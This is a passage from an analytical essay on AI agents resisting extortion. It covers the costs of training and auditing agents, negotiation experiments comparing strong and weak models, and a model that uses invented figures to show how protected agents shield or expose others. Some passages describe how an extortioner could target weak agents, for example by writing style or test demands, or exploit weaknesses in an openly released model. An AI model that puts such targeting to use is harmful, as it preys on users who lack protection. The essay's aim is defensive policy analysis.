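| Planning by simulation | Training | Simulations before every move |
| Low swap regret | Almost nothing | Many more rounds of experience |

Training costs are highest per customer for developers with few customers. Ten generations of a league in a small grid game would take an estimated 9,600 GPU-hours, or $19,200 at an assumed price of $2 per hour. That is a fifth of a cent per customer for a company with ten million customers, and $19.20 for a start-up with a thousand. If a realistic league needed a hundred times as much computation, the large company would pay 19 cents per customer and the start-up would pay $1,920.

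The cost of extra model calls is easier to estimate. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gives list prices for five models from 2025. The cheapest, DeepSeek-V3, cost $0.27 per million tokens read and $1.10 per million written, and OpenAI's o3 cost $2 and $8. Suppose an agent handles 100 ordinary messages a day, and checking each one for threats means reading 2,000 tokens and writing 500. The checks would add about $3 a month with DeepSeek-V3 and $24 with o3. Either amount is small compared with a single $100 demand, but a user who has never faced extortion may see no reason to pay for the checks.

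The experience an agent needs to protect itself is harder to buy. An agent with 100 actions that faced one demand a day would need 126 years to reach low swap regret. If a provider let 10,000 such agents learn together, they would need less than five days, provided the demands were similar enough. This protection therefore depends less on a user's income than on whether they belong to a large network.

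Refusing also costs money, however good the agent is. If Christiano's extortioner gave up after twenty refusals, the target would first have to absorb $3,000 of harm. A large company could bear that loss, but a small shop might have to pay the extortioner instead.

### What stronger agents gain

The evidence on unequal agents comes from ordinary bargaining, where an agent that refuses a deal loses only that deal. It therefore measures how well agents bargain, but not how well they resist extortion.

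The most realistic experiment is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco each got $100 to spend in a week-long market for their own belongings. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then did all the bargaining without consulting them. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

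Anthropic ran three more versions of the market in parallel. Every agent in the real market and in one of the copies used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These gaps were 12 to 13 percent of the average price, which was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent, and for $38 to the same buyer when Haiku was.

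The participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to prices or sales.

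The participants were volunteers from an AI company, and the market was friendly. The price gaps may also be larger than haggling alone would produce, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the trades. If Opus was better at finding promising deals, some of its advantage came from that.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the book-trading experiment from September, was more controlled. Employees in six offices each gave away a book, and each agent learned its owner's tastes in a five-minute chat. The researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiation results more than the instructions did. If the same is true of extortion, users of weak models cannot protect themselves by telling their agents to stand firm.

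Bergemann and colleagues, most of whom work at Yale, ran a much larger test. Five models played both buyer and seller against each other and themselves over the same 600 items, which made 15,000 negotiations. Each agent had a secret limit, the most it could pay or the least it could accept. When a deal was possible, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the two limits each side captured:

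| Model | Share captured as buyer | Share captured as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, then lowered its price to close the deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but still completed the fewest purchases.

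The result closest to extortion comes from the 200 items where no price suited both sides. The seller could have walked away, and in most pairings it nearly always did. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 percent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent. When o3 played both roles, the seller never did. Weaker agents can therefore give in even when they would lose nothing by refusing. The result does not show that stronger agents would refuse an extortioner, because giving in to one is the best response.

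Smaller models do worse in other tests too. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, paired DeepSeek-R1 with three weaker models. Weaker sellers received 7 to 14 percent less, and weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more, than in deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5-7B, the worst at keeping to a budget, overspent in about 12 percent of cases, and overspending was worse among buyers with low budgets. Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers who use small models on their own devices while merchants use large ones in the cloud.

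### A stronger agent need not be a dearer one

In Bergemann and colleagues' test, o3 and GPT-4.1 had the same list price, although o3's reasoning adds to the cost of using it. DeepSeek-V3 cost about a seventh as much as GPT-4.1 and did slightly better as a buyer. A model's advantage in bargaining also depends on its opponent, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which paired GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max in 1,440 negotiations.

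Specialised software can beat language models. In a simulated freight market, *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters against purpose-built negotiators. The two strongest negotiators won 32 of 36 comparisons with the language models and lost none. But another purpose-built agent, which had trained against rivals, earned less than all eight competing agents in two of three market conditions. The researchers attributed this to a mismatch between its training data and the data it received in use. A small developer could make the same mistake with a defence against extortion, even if training were free.

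Agents could also narrow existing gaps. According to 凤凰网, Michelle Vaccaro, an assistant professor at Harvard Business School who has run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, thinks capable models could give professional bargaining skills to people who have no time to learn them and cannot hire a negotiator. But if the strongest agents go mainly to people with the most resources, they could reinforce the advantages those people already have. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that agents could give users more power against online platforms, and leaves open whether the new inequality would be worse than the old.

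### How protected agents shield the rest, or expose them

Protection also affects people who don't have it. Christiano's extortioner gains $100 from each payment and spends $500 on each punishment, so it loses money once targets refuse more than one demand in six. Suppose it makes 1,000 demands a day on a population of 1,000 users. Protected agents always refuse, and the others refuse one time in a hundred. The table is an illustration based on invented figures, not an estimate of real extortion:

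| Users with protected agents | Daily profit if the extortioner cannot tell users apart | Daily profit if it can | Daily demands per unprotected user if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $94,000 | $94,000 | 1 |
| 10% | $34,600 | $94,000 | 1.1 |
| 20% | −$24,800 | $94,000 | 1.25 |
| 50% | −$203,000 | $94,000 | 2 |
| 90% | −$440,600 | $94,000 | 10 |

If the extortioner cannot tell which users have protection, extortion stops being worthwhile once about 16 percent of them have it. The rest are then safe without buying anything, much as vaccination also protects unvaccinated people.

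Unlike a virus, an extortioner can look for the unprotected. If it recognises them, it can make all 1,000 of its daily demands on them and lose nothing. When 90 percent of users have protection, each of the remaining 100 faces ten demands a day and loses about $1,000 a day until their money runs out. These would probably be the users who could not afford protection.

The extortioner only needs to recognise some of the protected agents and leave them alone. If 20 percent of users have protection, it breaks even by spotting one in four of them, as long as it never mistakes an unprotected agent for a protected one. If half have protection, it has to spot about four in five. So coverage just above the threshold gives unprotected users little security.

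The threshold also depends on the cost of doing harm. If an automated attack cost $50 instead of $500, extortion would be profitable until targets refused two-thirds of demands.

An extortioner might identify unprotected agents by their writing style, by the model they use, or by making a few test demands. The owner of a protected agent wants extortioners to know that it refuses demands, because then they will leave it alone. This conflicts with the interests of other owners, who are safer if extortioners cannot tell which agents are protected.

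Certifying agents' capabilities could leave weaker agents more exposed to extortion. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* reports a proposal to certify agents so that they deal only with others of similar capability. That might make ordinary bargaining fairer if everyone followed the rule, but an extortioner would not, and could use the certificates to find weak targets. A certificate showing only that an agent met a common minimum would reveal much less.

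### A standard and its barriers to entry

A mandatory standard would close these gaps by protecting every agent, but it could also keep small companies out of the market. They would have to spread the cost of training over fewer customers, and large companies would have an advantage in an audit based on real records even if the audit were free. The formula behind the proposed swap-regret audit requires about 7 million recorded demands for an agent that chooses only between paying and refusing. If each user's agent meets one demand every ten days, a company with ten million users would collect that many in a week, while one with a thousand users would need more than 190 years.

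If small companies left the market, the remaining companies could raise their prices. Sharp and colleagues separate the availability of agents from their quality, and a standard could improve quality but reduce availability. If the standard made each use more expensive, some people might have to give up their agents. An unprotected agent that saves its user $50 a month is still worth having if extortion costs that user $10 a month on average.

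Leaving protection to the market, however, requires users to judge something they can hardly see. Participants in Project Deal did not notice that weaker agents were getting them worse prices, even when they compared the results. Implicit extortion should be even harder to notice because it can look like bad luck. In the project's survey, 46 percent said they would pay for an agent like theirs, but the question was not about paying for a safer one. With a standard, users would not have to work out which agents were safe, and companies could not reserve protection for a premium tier.

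Lawmakers often exempt small companies from regulations to lower barriers to entry, but extortioners could then concentrate on those companies' customers. Subsidising small developers to train and audit their agents would avoid this.

No one has measured either side of this trade-off for extortion, because no such standard exists. Researchers have measured the price gaps between strong and weak agents, but the claims about lost competition and about users who would go without protection still rest on argument.

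### Sharing the cost

The simplest way to spread the cost of training is to release the trained model. Anyone could then run a protected agent without paying for a league. Sharp and colleagues point out that users of openly released weights still need computing power, engineering skill and practical experience, which favours those with more resources. Using a model through its developer's servers removes most of that burden but makes users dependent on the developer, who could release an update that weakens the model's resistance to extortion without their knowing.

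Open release also lets extortioners practise against an exact copy of the agent. This does no harm if the agent plays the generous strategy, but a league-trained agent may have hidden weaknesses. If many people use the same model, an extortioner that finds a weakness can exploit it against all of them.

Developers could share the extortioners they train against, instead of finished agents, so that each developer would not have to train its own extortioners. But a library of effective extortioners would also be useful to criminals. A testing service could lower this risk by running the extortioners on its own servers, where developers could train against them but not copy them. The service would also have to keep adding new extortioners.

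Bergemann and colleagues' training experiment suggests what a small developer could do with such a service. They taught Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then trained them further against GPT-4.1. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Training against GPT-4.1 brought the number of deals back up but lost some of the gains, because the reward was the same for accepting a bad deal as for walking away from it. The researchers recommend more varied opponents and an explicit penalty for accepting a loss. A penalty that protects against extortion would have to cover deals that leave the target better off than refusing would, which makes it harder to define.

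Governments could also pay for a basic protected agent for everyone. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* lists similar baseline services among the proposed remedies. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly between agents. If protective computation were scarce, an auction would help poorer users only if everyone had the same budget to bid with, because otherwise the richest would win.

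The burden of refusing could be shared too. In the illustration above, suppose 200 of the 1,000 users have agents that refuse. Refusing costs each of these users $50 a day more than paying would, or $10,000 a day in total, so a levy of $10 a day on every user would fully compensate them. If the extortioner took ten days to give up, the levy would raise $100,000, about what all 1,000 users together were losing to extortion each day. The scheme would need a way to verify refusals, and it would work only while the extortioner could not tell which users had agents that refuse.
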